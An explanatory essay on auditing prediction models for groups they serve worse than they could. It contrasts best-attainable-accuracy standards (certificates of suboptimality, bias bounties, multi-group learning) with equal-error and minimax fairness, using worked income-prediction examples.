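# Auditing prediction models for groups they serve worse than they could

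## What a subgroup audit measures

A prediction model uses recorded facts about a person to estimate something unknown, such as the person's income or the chance that an illness will get worse. Developers usually judge such a model by its average error over a whole population. That average can hide groups of people on whom the model does worse than it could, and a subgroup audit looks for those groups.

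In 2023, Globus-Harris, Harrison and colleagues ran a competition, described in *Diversified Ensembling*, in which university students predicted the yearly income of people in the southern United States who earned between $0 and $100,000. This is a regression task, because the prediction is a number and not a category. The data covered 485,906 people, with twenty-one features for each, including age, education, occupation, weekly hours and disability. The best model the teams built together had a typical error of about $17,010.

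That figure can hide large differences between groups. Suppose the typical error were $16,600 for 98 per cent of the population and $30,000 for the other 2 per cent. The overall typical error would be $16,972, only $372 more than without the small group. A developer who checked only the overall error would have no reason to look further. Okoroafor (2026), in *Sample-Optimal Multi-Group Learning with an ERM Oracle*, makes the same point about medicine: a doctor can learn little about older patients or the patients of one clinic from a good average over all patients, and some other model might be far more accurate for either group.

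### Groups, weights and errors

Write x for a person's recorded features, y for the true outcome and f for the model under audit, so that f(x) is its prediction. A group, or subgroup, is any set of people that a rule g picks out by reading the features:

g(x) = 1 for members, g(x) = 0 for everyone else.

Women over sixty who work part-time form a group in this sense. So do the people who fit some long combination of age, occupation and hours, even if the group has no name. One person usually belongs to many groups.

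The group weight w is the share of the population that belongs to the group, or equally the probability that a person drawn at random is a member:

w = Pr[g(x) = 1].

In the income data about 2.3 per cent of people report difficulty hearing, so that group has a weight of about 0.023.

For one person, the squared error is the square of the difference between prediction and outcome, (f(x) − y)². Squaring makes an overestimate count the same as an underestimate, and makes an error twice as large count four times as much. The average over the population is the mean squared error:

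L(f) = E[(f(x) − y)²],

where E stands for "the average of". Its square root is back in dollars, and this root mean squared error is the "typical error" of the paragraphs above. (Globus-Harris and colleagues label their results "squared error", but the assignment they gave students speaks of root mean squared error. A mean squared error of 17,010 would imply a typical error of $130, which is not believable for incomes.)

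Group-conditional error is the same average over members only:

L(f, g) = E[(f(x) − y)² | g(x) = 1],

where the upright bar means "given that". The overall error is a weighted mix of the error inside the group and the error outside it:

L(f) = w · L(f, g) + (1 − w) · (mean squared error of non-members).

A group with a weight of 0.02 therefore makes up only a fiftieth of the mix, so the hypothetical 2 per cent above could fare badly with little effect on the total.

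Nobody observes a whole population, so an auditor has to estimate these quantities from a sample. The choice of sample matters a good deal. Anyone who tries enough rules on one dataset will sooner or later come across a small set of people on whom the model did badly by chance. The usual protection is holdout data: labelled examples, meaning people whose true outcome is on record, that the auditor never sees and that somebody else uses to check the auditor's findings. If n people in the holdout data belong to the group, the estimate of the group-conditional error is

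(1/n) · Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)², with the sum running over those n people.

The income competition illustrates the difference this makes. The organisers gave the teams 70 per cent of the data, used 15 per cent to decide which submissions to accept, and kept the last 15 per cent for a final test. The finished model had a typical error of about $15,425 on the teams' data, $16,900 on the data used to decide acceptance and $17,010 on the final test. The $110 gap between the last two figures may be partly due to chance. The gap of nearly $1,500 between the first two is the usual result of measuring a model on the data used to fit it.

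### Avoidable and unavoidable error

Two people can share every recorded feature and still earn different amounts. A model that reads only those features has to give both the same prediction, so it must be wrong about at least one of them. Under squared error the best it can do is to predict the average outcome among people with those features:

f*(x) = E[y | x].

This is the best possible predictor, or Bayes-optimal model. With it, the error on any group splits into two parts. Start with the error on one person and add and subtract f*(x):

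f(x) − y = (f(x) − f*(x)) + (f*(x) − y).

Now square both sides and average over everyone who has the features x. The first bracket is the same for all of them, so its square stays as it is. The square of the second bracket averages to the variance of the outcome among these people, Var(y | x). The expansion also contains a cross term, 2(f(x) − f*(x))(f*(x) − y), and it averages to zero because f*(x) is the mean of y for exactly these people. Averaging what remains over the members of the group gives

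L(f, g) = E[(f(x) − f*(x))² | g(x) = 1] + E[Var(y | x) | g(x) = 1].

The first term is the avoidable part of the error. It measures how far the model's predictions are from the best possible ones, and it would be zero if f* replaced f. The second term is the unavoidable part, because it does not depend on the model f.

A group's total error can be very different from its avoidable error. Suppose that, given the recorded features, an office clerk is equally likely to earn $35,000 or $45,000 and a market trader is equally likely to earn $10,000 or $70,000. Both average $40,000, so f* predicts that amount for each. A model predicts $40,000 for traders and $50,000 for clerks. With income in units of $100,000, its mean squared error is 0.09 on traders, all of it unavoidable, and 0.0125 on clerks, of which 0.01 is avoidable. The model could therefore do better only on clerks, even though its error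 on traders is about seven times as large.

The model f* is best for each combination of features, so it is also best on every group those features define, with no tradeoff between groups. Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth (2022) point out that, conversely, a model is the best possible predictor if no other model beats it on any group. Any suboptimal model is therefore beaten by another model on some group. *An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties* calls that group and the better model, taken together, a certificate of suboptimality.

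All of this depends on the model having group membership as an input. A developer may leave sex out of the features, for instance, while an auditor wants to know how well the model serves women. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) therefore distinguishes the best predictor that uses only the other features from the best predictor that also uses group membership. The two are the same when membership adds no information about the outcome beyond what the other features provide. Otherwise, a model that uses membership can be expected to do better, and some of the error that looked unavoidable came from leaving membership out.

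### Why high error alone does not show a fault

If a photograph is too blurred for anyone to make out the face, every recognition model will do badly on it, so a high error on blurred photographs is no evidence against a particular model. In the bias bounty paper, Globus-Harris and colleagues give the similar example of partly covered faces. Because of such cases, they require an auditor to submit a better model along with the group.

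The same thing happens with less obvious groups. For yes-or-no outcomes, Pfohl and colleagues show that even the best possible predictor will generally perform differently from one group to another, because the groups' circumstances differ. This follows from the formula above. An outcome with probability p has variance p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and 0.09 when p is 0.1. A group with many borderline members therefore has a higher minimum error than one with mostly clear cases, even when the features predict the outcome in the same way in both.

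In *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018) split the avoidable error into two parts that a developer can reduce in different ways. Each new training sample would produce a slightly different model. The first part, bias in the statistical sense, is the distance between f* and the average of all those models, and a more flexible type of model can reduce it. The second is the scatter of the individual models around their average, which more training examples can reduce. They call the unavoidable error noise, and a developer can reduce it only by measuring additional variables.

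Their case studies include one gap of each sort, though an auditor who saw only the gaps could not have told which was which. A model that predicted book review ratings from the text had a mean squared error of 0.224 for reviews of male authors and 0.358 for reviews of female authors. The results suggested that more examples from the less represented gender might close this gap completely. A model that predicted whether a person earns more than $50,000 made more errors on men. One of their estimates put the lowest achievable error rate between 0.10 and 0.19 for men and between 0.04 and 0.07 for women, so a good part of that gap may be due to noise.

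"Unavoidable" error is error that no model could remove using only the features on record. *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups* (2019) gives the example of an entrance exam whose score depends entirely on what a student knows. A model with full access to that knowledge would make no errors. In practice, the model has only earlier exam results, the name of the school and a letter of recommendation, which are imperfect signs of what the student knows. The resulting differences in error between groups persist even with unlimited data.

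In real data f* is unknown, so an auditor cannot simply compute the two parts. Chen and colleagues note that no estimate of the noise is guaranteed to approach the truth, however much data there is, without further assumptions about the population. A comparison between two models gets round the difficulty. Let h be an alternative to f, and call the difference in their errors on the group the improvement, Δ. The unavoidable part is the same for both models and cancels:

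Δ = L(f, g) − L(h, g) = E[(f(x) − f*(x))² | g(x) = 1] − E[(h(x) − f*(x))² | g(x) = 1].

The last term cannot be negative, so Δ is never larger than the avoidable error of f. An improvement of 0.03 proves that at least 0.03 of the error was avoidable, and the true amount may be higher if h is imperfect. Failing to find an improvement does not prove that f has no avoidable error, since a better model may exist that nobody has tried.

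Researchers differ in what they compare a model against. *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups* (2023) ranks groups by the classifier's error minus that of a baseline, so that a group that is hard for both does not rank at the top. Sun, Chzhen and colleagues (2026), in *A general condition for fast rates in multi-group learning*, compare a model on each group with the model from a fixed class that does best on that group, and call the difference excess risk. If every model in the class is poor on some group, the excess risk there can be zero even when a model outside the class could avoid much of the error.

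### Three invented groups

The rest of this discussion uses one example. A model predicts income in units of $100,000. Predictions and outcomes both lie between 0 and 1, so squared error does too. An auditor examines three groups.

| Group | Weight (w) | Error of the audited model | Error of the best known alternative | Improvement (Δ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.050 | 0.047 | 0.003 |
| B | 0.02 | 0.080 | 0.050 | 0.030 |
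| C | 0.05 | 0.090 | no better alternative | none |

The typical error on group A is about $22,400, and the alternative would reduce it to $21,700. On group B it is about $28,300 and could fall to $22,400. Group C has the largest typical error, $30,000, but no alternative reduces it. The market traders, whose incomes are hard to predict from the recorded features, would produce the same figure. At least three eighths of the squared error on group B is avoidable, compared with roughly a sixteenth on group A, but group A has fifteen times as many members. Whether either finding counts depends on the audit's threshold.

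People disagree about what the developer of this model owes the three groups. One view, the basis of multi-group learning, is that every group should get the best accuracy attainable for it. By that standard, A and B have grounds for complaint but C does not. A second view is that errors should be equal across groups or, in the version known as minimax fairness, that the error of the worst-served group should be as low as possible. Under this view, the main concern is C. A third view is that predictions should be unbiased within groups. This means that they should match outcomes on average among all members of each group (multiaccuracy) or, more strictly, among members of each group who receive the same prediction (multicalibration).

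## The view that every group should get the best accuracy attainable for it

Blum and Lykouris (2019), in *Advancing subgroup fairness via sleeping experts*, argue that members of a group often want accurate predictions about themselves and care much less whether predictions for other groups are equally accurate. They use cases such as a place in an honours class, which helps a student only if she can do the work and otherwise hurts her record, and a small loan, which can leave a borrower worse off if she can't repay it.

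They therefore define a prediction rule f as unfair to a group, relative to a family of rules, if some other rule in the family does significantly better on that group. They call the better rule a witness of the unfairness, and it may come from the developer, an outside party or the group itself. On this view, a group is wronged when the developer does not use an available better way of predicting for its members.

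Blum and Lykouris also put the point in terms of incentives. They suppose that each group has a representative, who can withdraw the group from a shared lending system and set up an agency that serves only its members, using the best rule the representative knows. If the shared system already does nearly as well for the group as that rule would, the group gains little by leaving. Game theorists call such an arrangement individually rational. The whole population can count as one of the groups, so the same condition covers the developer's interest in overall accuracy.

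Sometimes nobody has defined the relevant group in advance. *Simple and near-optimal algorithms for hidden stratification and multi-group learning* (Tosh and Hsu, 2021) describes a classifier for detecting lung cancer in medical images. Aggressive cancers may be rarer than other kinds, so the classifier can have high overall accuracy while making most of its errors on the patients who most need treatment.

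Blum and Lykouris accept that the argument from what groups want works only where the person and the developer both want an accurate prediction. They think comparisons between groups are useful for finding inequities in cases like reoffending risk scores, where a defendant wants a low score whether or not it is accurate.

### Why one model can serve every group

Under squared error, a single predictor can give every group the best accuracy attainable for it, even though each person belongs to many groups. The best possible predictor f* has the lowest expected error for each combination of features, and a group's error is an average over such combinations. For example, a woman over sixty counts towards the error for women and the error for people over sixty, and the prediction f* gives her is best for both.

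The same holds when people disagree about how to measure error. *Panprediction* (Balakrishnan, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a hospital where an intensive-care doctor counts wrong yes-or-no calls and an actuary wants precise probabilities. For a yes-or-no outcome, f* is the true probability given the features. Each user can work out from it the decision that minimises their own loss, so f* satisfies all of them on every group.

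Tradeoffs between groups arise when the developer restricts the kind of model. Suppose every model must predict the same income for everybody, and the population consists of two equal-sized groups whose incomes average $40,000 and $60,000. With income measured in units of $100,000, predicting $40,000 adds nothing to the first group's unavoidable squared error and 0.04 to the second's. Predicting $50,000 adds 0.01 to each. Between the two averages, any change that reduces one group's error increases the other's. A model that predicts $40,000 for the first group and $60,000 for the second would remove the tradeoff, but the restriction rules it out. In a summary of their bias bounty paper, Globus-Harris and colleagues say the key to avoiding the usual tradeoff is to let the class of models grow as auditors identify new groups.

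The choice of error measure matters too. Blum and Lykouris give an example with two overlapping groups, described here as a lending decision. Each group has 100 members, and 20 people belong to both. The 80 who belong only to the first group would all repay a loan, and the 80 who belong only to the second would all default. Ten of the 20 shared members would repay, but the features do not reveal which ten. A model's error on each group is the average of the share of the group's defaulters who get a loan and the share of its repayers who are refused one.

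The first group does best if the lender refuses all the shared members, which turns away 10 of the group's 90 repayers and approves none of its defaulters, for a score of 1/18. The second group does best if the lender approves all the shared members, which also gives a score of 1/18. The lender cannot do both. If it approves a random fraction p of the shared members, it approves a fraction p of the first group's defaulters and refuses a fraction 1 − p of the second group's repayers. At least one of these fractions is 1/2 or more, so at least one group scores 1/4 or worse.

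The conflict disappears if each group is judged by its number of mistakes instead. Whatever the lender does with the 20 shared members, it can expect to be wrong about ten of them, so each group has ten mistakes per hundred members, the fewest possible for either. Blum and Lykouris explain that when the measure is an average over people, a mistake about one person counts the same in every group she belongs to. With the two rates, a wrongly approved loan counts more in a group with few defaulters.

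Squared error is an average over people, so every group can have its best attainable squared error at once. In *Multi-group Agnostic PAC Learnability*, Rothblum and Yona (2021) identify which other measures allow this. They assume that for each person, taken alone, exactly one prediction is best. Every group can then have its best attainable result at once if and only if those individual best predictions also minimise the loss over any population. The condition is necessary because the groups may include the whole population as well as a small group for each combination of features. If other predictions gave the whole population a lower loss than the individual best ones, either the population or one of the small groups would have to fall short of its best attainable result.

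### Certificates of suboptimality

Let g be a group with positive weight and h a model that reads the same features as f. The pair (g, h) is a certificate of suboptimality against f if

L(h, g) < L(f, g),

or in other words if the improvement Δ is greater than zero. In their bias bounty paper, Globus-Harris and colleagues build on the fact that f is the best possible predictor exactly when no certificate against it exists. For squared error the proof is short, because Δ equals the avoidable error of f on the group minus that of h.

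Suppose first that f is the best possible predictor, f*. Its avoidable error is then zero. The avoidable error of h cannot be negative, so Δ is zero or less for every g and every h, and no certificate exists.

Now suppose that f is not the best possible predictor. Then f(x) differs from f*(x) for some set of feature combinations that covers a positive share of the population. Define g to pick out exactly those people:

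g(x) = 1 if f(x) ≠ f*(x), and g(x) = 0 otherwise.

This is a legitimate group because f and f* both depend only on the features. We can use f* as the alternative h, since it has no avoidable error. The avoidable error of f on this group is an average of positive squares, so Δ > 0 and the pair (g, f*) is a certificate.

An auditor can't use the proof as a method, because it relies on f*, which is unknown. Globus-Harris and colleagues note that a model can be worse than the best possible one even when no one could show this with a feasible amount of data and computation.

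The rule g that defines a group can use people's features but not their outcomes. Otherwise, an auditor could make unavoidable error look avoidable. The market traders, for example, earn either $10,000 or $70,000, and the model's error of 0.09 on them is all unavoidable. An auditor who could choose people after seeing their incomes could select only the traders who earned $70,000, offer a model that predicts $70,000, and appear to reduce the error from 0.09 to zero.

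The auditor might then write a long rule about age, hours and occupation that happens to pick out only high-earning traders in the data at hand. The holdout check that Globus-Harris and colleagues require would reveal this, because the rule selects traders of both kinds when applied to new people. The auditor's model is exactly right about half of them and wrong by $60,000 about the rest, so its error is 0.18, twice that of the model under audit.

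The model h shows that the error was avoidable, and it can be very simple. The office clerks in the earlier example earn $40,000 on average, so an h that predicts $40,000 for everyone removes all the avoidable error on clerks. This h would be a poor model of incomes in general, but it only has to be more accurate than f within the group.

In the running example, the rule that defines group B and the better alternative for its members form a certificate. Group A also has a certificate, with an improvement only a tenth as large, but until an audit sets a threshold, A's complaint is as sound as B's. Group C has the largest error of the three but no certificate, so on this view its members have no complaint against this model.

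A certificate shows that the alternative model does better for B on average, but some members of B may still be worse off under it. If the features identify those members, they form a smaller group on which the old model does better, and that group and the old model together form a certificate against the new model.

### Multi-group learning

The same standard can guide the training of a model from the start. In multi-group learning, the developer fixes a collection of groups 𝒢 and a class of alternative models ℋ, known as the benchmark class. The aim is a single model f such that, for every group g in 𝒢,

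L(f, g) ≤ min L(h, g) + ε, with the minimum over all h in ℋ,

where ε is a small allowance. Each group has its own minimum, so the benchmark model can differ from group to group. Put in terms of certificates, no pair with g from 𝒢 and h from ℋ may improve on f by more than ε.

Rothblum and Yona show how this differs from ordinary training. Suppose every classifier in ℋ divides people by a straight boundary. One boundary classifies a large group almost perfectly but does badly on a small group, and another does the reverse. Ordinary training minimizes overall error, so it can choose the large group's boundary. Multi-group learning rules that out, because a much better boundary for the small group exists. There may be no straight boundary that is good enough for both groups, so f may have to come from outside ℋ.

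If the groups do not overlap, the developer can use each group's best model for its own members. The problem is harder when groups overlap or when there are many of them. Okoroafor points out that separate models are no solution when the groups are, say, all those that a small decision tree could define. Tosh and Hsu show that a simple form of model is still enough. It is an ordered list of rules, each pairing a group with a model in ℋ, and a person's prediction comes from the first rule whose group includes them.

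The idea began with Blum and Lykouris, who studied people arriving one at a time, without assuming that they come from a fixed population. They adapted a technique called sleeping experts, in which each group's rules are "experts" that give advice only when a member of that group arrives. The algorithm learns from experience how much weight to give each rule. With N rules in all, its total loss on a group of T people exceeds that of the group's best rule by at most about √(T log N). Per member, this bound is about √(log N / T), which halves when the group becomes four times as large. No group gains by leaving, in the sense that the benefit of a separate agency shrinks towards zero as the algorithm learns from more of the group's members.

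Rothblum and Yona then formulated the problem for an ordinary training sample and named it multi-group agnostic learning. "Agnostic" means they do not assume that any model in ℋ is correct. Later in 2021, Tosh and Hsu published a procedure that repeatedly looks for a certificate and revises the model, and Globus-Harris and colleagues independently developed an equivalent one.

When the benchmark class ℋ is fixed, "best attainable" means the best accuracy any model in ℋ achieves for a group, and the standard covers only the groups in 𝒢. Rothblum and Yona warn that a developer who wanted to discriminate could exploit the choices of ℋ and 𝒢, by deleting the features that define a group or by filling ℋ with models that are bad for it. Okoroafor mentions the extreme case where ℋ contains a single model, which then meets the standard perfectly without any data.

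The choice of groups can weaken the guarantee just as much. Blum and Lykouris construct an example, for a different purpose, in which 𝒢 contains the whole population and one half of it. One rule is wrong 20 per cent of the time in each half. Another is always wrong on the listed half and never wrong on the other, so it is wrong 50 per cent of the time overall. A model with a 20 per cent error rate in each half matches the best rule for each listed group, even though the second rule would make no mistakes on the unlisted half. Adding that half to 𝒢 would reveal the failure.

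A bias bounty, a contest in which outsiders submit certificates, removes part of this problem because it has no fixed ℋ. Anyone may submit a model of any kind for any group that the features can define, but the developer still chooses the features.

Globus-Harris and colleagues describe regions in the income competition where a model's performance is "provably suboptimal". This means only that the model does worse than a specific alternative on a specific group in the population the data came from. Because the evidence comes from a sample, the proof has a small chance of error, which more holdout data can reduce.

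A certificate applies only to the population its data came from, so one based on incomes in the southern states is no evidence about incomes in New York. A model can also appear to serve a group well only because the data collectors missed the group's typical members. The bias bounty paper lists this as a failure its method cannot detect, because nobody has labelled examples of the missing people.

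### Whether it leaves too much inequality

If the developer of the income model accepted both certificates, the typical error would fall for groups A and B but remain $30,000 for group C. A member of C could fairly question whether the standard has helped her.

Its defenders answer that making the model worse for A and B would not help C. Blum and Lykouris give the example of a health system that deliberately treats the majority worse because it lacks the data to treat a minority well, and call this clearly inappropriate.

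This answer explains why the others should keep their accuracy, but it does nothing for C. Globus-Harris and colleagues go further in the competition paper. They say that if even the best possible model does much worse on one group than on another, fairness becomes a question about data, and perhaps the developer should collect different features or more examples. A bounty can help show where better data are needed. If a group's error stays high after many people have tried to reduce it, the bias bounty paper treats this as evidence that the data represent the group poorly.

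That is a useful diagnosis if people really have tried, but it does not fully answer the objection, because the standard of best attainable accuracy does not oblige anyone to collect data. A developer could fully meet the standard and leave group C at $30,000 indefinitely. Anyone who thinks C is owed better measurement needs a further principle. The competition paper concedes that other notions of fairness may suit some uses better.

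### Whether it asks too much of the auditor

A patients' organisation may have good evidence that a model does badly for its members but nobody on its staff who could train a better one, so its complaint would fail under a rule that requires certificates.

The income competition gives some idea of how heavy the burden is. The participants were students of computer science, data science and related subjects, who had about 340,000 labelled records and more than a month to work. The shared model was fairly accurate at the start, and only eleven of the forty-five teams got any improvements to it accepted, twenty in all. Each team also made between 5 and 42 updates to its own model, which started as a decision tree with a single split.

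Certificates therefore become harder to find as the model improves. This is partly desirable, because a good model should be hard to fault. But auditors with limited resources can also fail to find certificates against a mediocre model.

Once an auditor has chosen a group, they can find h by ordinary model training on that group's members alone. In the bias bounty paper's experiments, Globus-Harris and colleagues trained one decision tree for each of eleven demographic groups in census data. Some of the trees passed the holdout check and others failed. The main danger is training on too few people. Students in the competition reported that a model trained this way tends to fit those people's peculiarities and then fails on new people.

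A computer can also search for both halves of the certificate together. For yes-or-no outcomes, Globus-Harris and colleagues train a model that can answer yes, no, or "defer", which leaves the decision to the audited model. The new model gains a point when it is right and the audited model is wrong, loses a point when it is wrong and the audited model is right, and scores zero when it defers. The people on whom it does not defer form the group g, and its answers for them are h. The highest-scoring model gives the pair with the largest weighted improvement w·Δ. On income data from thirteen states, this search usually stopped finding improvements after two to five rounds.

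Okoroafor proves that finding the best pair of group and model can be computationally intractable, even when it is easy to find the best group or the best model alone. The proof shows that a method for finding the best pair could also divide a network into two parts with as many links as possible between them, which is a well-known hard problem. Finding a good pair may still be feasible, and a certificate requires only that.

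In the competition, 13.6 per cent of automated submissions were accepted, compared with 25.8 per cent of those that students designed by hand. These rates must mostly reflect the teams' own models, because only about one in two hundred submissions to the shared model was accepted. Three of the nineteen accepted pairs in the analysis of the shared model came from automated methods. The participants were students in a single course, so the comparison may reflect their methods more than automated search in general.

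The definition allows different people to supply the two halves of a certificate, the group and the better rule for it. Blum and Lykouris let the better rule come from anyone, including the developer. A patients' organisation could name the group, and the developer, who already has the data and the staff, could try to train a better model for it. If that attempt failed, the organisation would need some way to check that it had been serious, such as access for an outside expert to repeat it.

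## The view that errors should be equal, or the worst error as low as possible

A patients' organisation that cannot train a better model may still be able to show that the existing one has a mean squared error of 0.05 on its members and 0.02 on everyone else. It only needs labelled records from both groups, so that it can average the model's squared errors on each. On this view, the $30,000 typical error on group C counts against the income model even if nobody knows how to reduce it.

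The moral argument is about who bears the mistakes. Prediction errors lead to misallocated loans, badly targeted treatments and poor school placements. In *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025) describe a planner who cares about how errors fall across groups as well as their overall size. They note that credit scores are a noisier signal of default for historically underserved groups. A lender that uses those scores as well as anyone could has met the standard of best attainable accuracy, but it still predicts less accurately for borrowers with thin credit records, which may not be their fault.

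Discrimination law also compares groups. *Fair Regression* (Agarwal, Dudík and Wu, 2019) quotes the "four-fifths rule" from US employment guidelines, under which the selection rate for any race, sex or ethnic group must be at least 80 per cent of the highest group's rate. The rule covers selection rates, not error rates, but Fallah and colleagues say that large, systematic gaps in error rates may also break anti-discrimination law.

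Another argument for this view is that a developer who must close a gap and cannot do it by retraining has to look for better data. Fallah and colleagues work out how to divide a fixed number of new examples between two groups that share one linear model. If the features predict the outcome in much the same way in both groups, more of the examples should come from the group that matters more to the planner and whose features vary more. If the groups differ greatly, and the developer has no other source of information about their features, roughly equal numbers work better.

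### Criteria for numerical predictions

*FairMT* (2025), a paper on training one model for several tasks, observes that regression has no universally adopted measure of group fairness. The simplest criterion that compares errors is equality:

L(f, g₁) = L(f, g₂) for every pair of groups.

Fallah and colleagues measure departures from it by the absolute difference between the two mean squared errors.

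Agarwal and colleagues define bounded group loss, which instead puts a ceiling ζ on every group's error:

L(f, g) ≤ ζ for every group g.

Among the models that meet the ceiling, the developer chooses the one with the lowest overall error. In the running example, a ceiling of 0.085 rules out the audited model because of group C alone. A ceiling of 0.060 rules it out because of both B and C, but the better alternative for B would lower that group's error to 0.050. No known model gets C under either ceiling. Agarwal and colleagues treat such a failure as a sign that the group needs better data. Someone still has to choose ζ by judging how much error people can tolerate in a particular use.

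Minimax fairness needs no such number. The developer takes a class of models ℋ and a collection of groups 𝒢, and looks for the model whose largest group error is smallest:

min over h in ℋ of ( max over g in 𝒢 of L(h, g) ).

The result is also the lowest ceiling that any model in ℋ can meet.

Taken alone, this criterion depends only on the error for the worst-served group. The largest error in the running example is 0.090, on group C, and it stays there whether or not the developer improves the predictions for A and B. *Minimax Pareto Fairness* (Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro, 2020) therefore considers only efficient models, meaning those for which no other model in the class lowers one group's error without raising another's. *Minimax Group Fairness* (Diana, Gill and colleagues, 2020) chooses the model with the lowest overall error among those that keep every group's error under the ceiling.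 If the class contains a model with the improvements for A and B, either rule favours it over the audited one.

### When equality helps nobody

Suppose two groups of equal size do not overlap, and their lowest attainable errors are 0.02 and 0.05 (typical errors of $14,100 and $22,400 in the income example). No model can bring the second group below 0.05, so the errors can be equal only if the first group's rises to at least 0.05. The developer could do this by tossing a coin for each member of the first group and moving the prediction $17,300 up or down. The shifts average zero, so they add their variance, 0.03, to the group's squared error. This raises the overall error from 0.035 to 0.05 without helping anyone in the second group.

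Diana and colleagues show that this problem is general. Suppose some model in ℋ has the same error e on every group. The minimax model is the one in ℋ with the smallest largest group error, so its error on any group is at most e. Every group therefore does at least as well under the minimax model as under the equal-error model.

They also compared the two criteria on real data. In one test, the models predicted hourly bicycle rentals in Seoul, with the four seasons as the groups. Equalizing errors changed the results only for winter and autumn, raising their errors to the minimax model's highest error. In another test, the models used arrest records from Broward County, Florida, to predict reoffending, with groups based on race and sex. The minimax model had error rates between about 0.295 and 0.325, while the equal-error model had rates of 0.38 to 0.39 for every group. This second comparison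 is weaker evidence about the principle because neither method is guaranteed to find its best solution for yes-or-no predictions, so some of the difference may come from the algorithms.

Philosophers call this kind of equality levelling down. In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) object to an advantaged group's losing out for the sake of fairness only when the loss shrinks a difference without helping the disadvantaged group. In cancer detection, such a loss means missing more people who have cancer. They argue that imposing it shows a lack of concern for the people affected and wastes an opportunity to help those who were badly served. It also conflicts with several theories of justice: neither prioritarians, who give extra weight to benefits for the worst off, nor sufficientarians, who want everybody to have enough, have a reason to want the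 coin tosses.

A defender of equal errors can reply that a new measurement might lower the second group's limit to 0.03 and remove most of the gap. This is a good reason to investigate gaps, but a less convincing defence of an equality rule, because a developer could also satisfy the rule by replacing some predictions with coin tosses, which would cost less than collecting new data.

Several proposals keep the pressure on developers but remove that shortcut. *FairMT* uses a one-sided penalty, which applies only to groups that do worse than the best-served one. Mittelstadt and colleagues recommend minimum acceptable rates, such as a share of cancers that a screening system must detect in every group. Bounded group loss is the counterpart for numerical predictions and sets a ceiling on each group's error. With a ceiling of 0.04, the first group keeps its error of 0.02, and the developer must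 find better data for the second or leave the model unused.

Levelling down might still be defensible if it brought some wider social benefit, but Mittelstadt and colleagues conclude that researchers in fair machine learning do not carry out the measurement and analysis needed to justify it on that ground.

### What minimax fairness costs

Minimax fairness leaves the first group's error at 0.02 in the example above, so it avoids the pointless loss. It can still reduce overall accuracy when one model from a fixed class has to serve everybody.

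The case where every model must predict the same income for everyone shows how. One group averages $40,000 and the other $60,000. Suppose the first group now makes up 90 per cent of the population, and the unavoidable error is 0.02 in both groups.

| Prediction for everyone | Error on larger group | Error on smaller group | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| $42,000 (lowest overall error) | 0.0204 | 0.0524 | 0.0236 |
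| $50,000 (minimax) | 0.0300 | 0.0300 | 0.0300 |

The minimax prediction cuts the typical error on the smaller group from $22,900 to $17,300 and raises it on the larger group from $14,300 to $17,300. Overall squared error rises by 27 per cent. The larger group's loss makes the smaller group's gain possible, so this is not levelling down. Whether the exchange is fair depends on how much weight each group deserves. Fallah and colleagues point out that a planner might give a group with 90 per cent of the population a weight of 0.9, or might weight both groups equally so that the larger does not overshadow the smaller. Equal weights would also give a prediction of $50,000 here.

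Here too, a model that could tell the groups apart would avoid the tradeoff. Martinez and colleagues show that, with unlimited data and no restriction on the class of models, the tradeoff disappears when group membership doesn't help predict the outcome once the features are known, or when membership can be predicted almost perfectly from the features. Developers are not always free to create the second situation. Fallah and colleagues write that, in the United States, people commonly read the Equal Credit Opportunity Act as forbidding lenders to use different models for different groups, and that Title VII of the Civil Rights Act discourages such models in hiring.

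Minimax training can work within those limits because it needs group membership only while the model is learning. Diana and colleagues first weight each group by its share of the population and train a model to minimise the weighted error. They then multiply each group's weight by exp(η · error), where η is the step size, so badly served groups count more in the next round. The final predictor picks at random among the models from all the rounds. With K groups, its largest group error is within ε of the minimum after ln K / (2ε²) rounds, or about 6,900 rounds for four groups and an ε of 0.01. When they applied the method to crime rates in American communities, the largest group error fell and the overall error rose.

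These requirements do not always reduce overall accuracy by much. *Fairness-informed Pareto Optimization* (2026) compared five training strategies, including minimax, and found that their average accuracy differed little relative to the variation between runs. Slightly loosening a limit on group error rates can also recover much of the lost accuracy. In the Broward County data, a false positive is a wrong prediction that someone will reoffend. Keeping every group's false positive rate at zero gave an overall error rate of 0.44, and allowing a rate of 5 per cent lowered it to 0.39.

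A more serious difficulty is that some groups are harder to predict than others. The minimax criterion would favour a model that lowered the error on group C from 0.0900 to 0.0899 even if it raised the error on group A from 0.047 to 0.089. One way round this is minimax regret, which measures each group's excess risk over the best model in the class for that group and minimises the largest excess.

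Han, Banerjee and Sun (2026), in *Maximin Relative Improvement*, show that minimax regret can also serve a group badly. They predicted the incomes of white and non-white workers in North Dakota from age alone. For each group, they measured how much the best model for that group improved on predicting an average income. This potential improvement was about ten times as large for non-white workers as for white workers. The minimax regret model achieved 82 per cent of the potential improvement for non-white workers but minus 74 per cent for white workers, so the plain average would have served white workers better.

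Han and colleagues propose making the smallest of these percentages as large as possible. If f₀ predicts the average and h_g is the best model in the class for group g, the percentage comes from the ratio

(L(f₀, g) − L(f, g)) / (L(f₀, g) − L(h_g, g)).

In North Dakota this gave both groups 57 per cent. The criterion combines elements of both views, because it compares groups with one another but measures each against what is attainable for that group. An auditor who uses it also has to estimate h_g, so two averages are no longer enough.

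### Gaps in predictions and gaps in errors

Many fairness methods aim to give two groups the same average prediction, which is different from giving them the same error. In the earlier example, the best possible predictor gives office clerks and market traders the same figure, so their average predictions are equal, but its squared error is 0.0025 on clerks and 0.09 on traders.

Hounzinhin, Ratnani and El Akri (2026), in *Hiding a Gap Does Not Close It*, a paper from November 2026, calculate the least that it can cost to remove a gap in average predictions. Let p₀ and p₁ be the two groups' shares of the population and D the gap under the best possible predictor. Let R² be the share of the variance in group membership that the features explain. Any model that uses the same features and has no gap must have a mean squared error at least

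p₀ · p₁ · D² / R²

above the best possible.

Changing the best prediction by d(x) adds the average of d(x)² to the squared error. To remove the gap, the changes must have a fixed covariance with group membership. The changes that meet this condition while adding the least error are proportional to how far a person's probability of membership, given the features, lies above or below the average.

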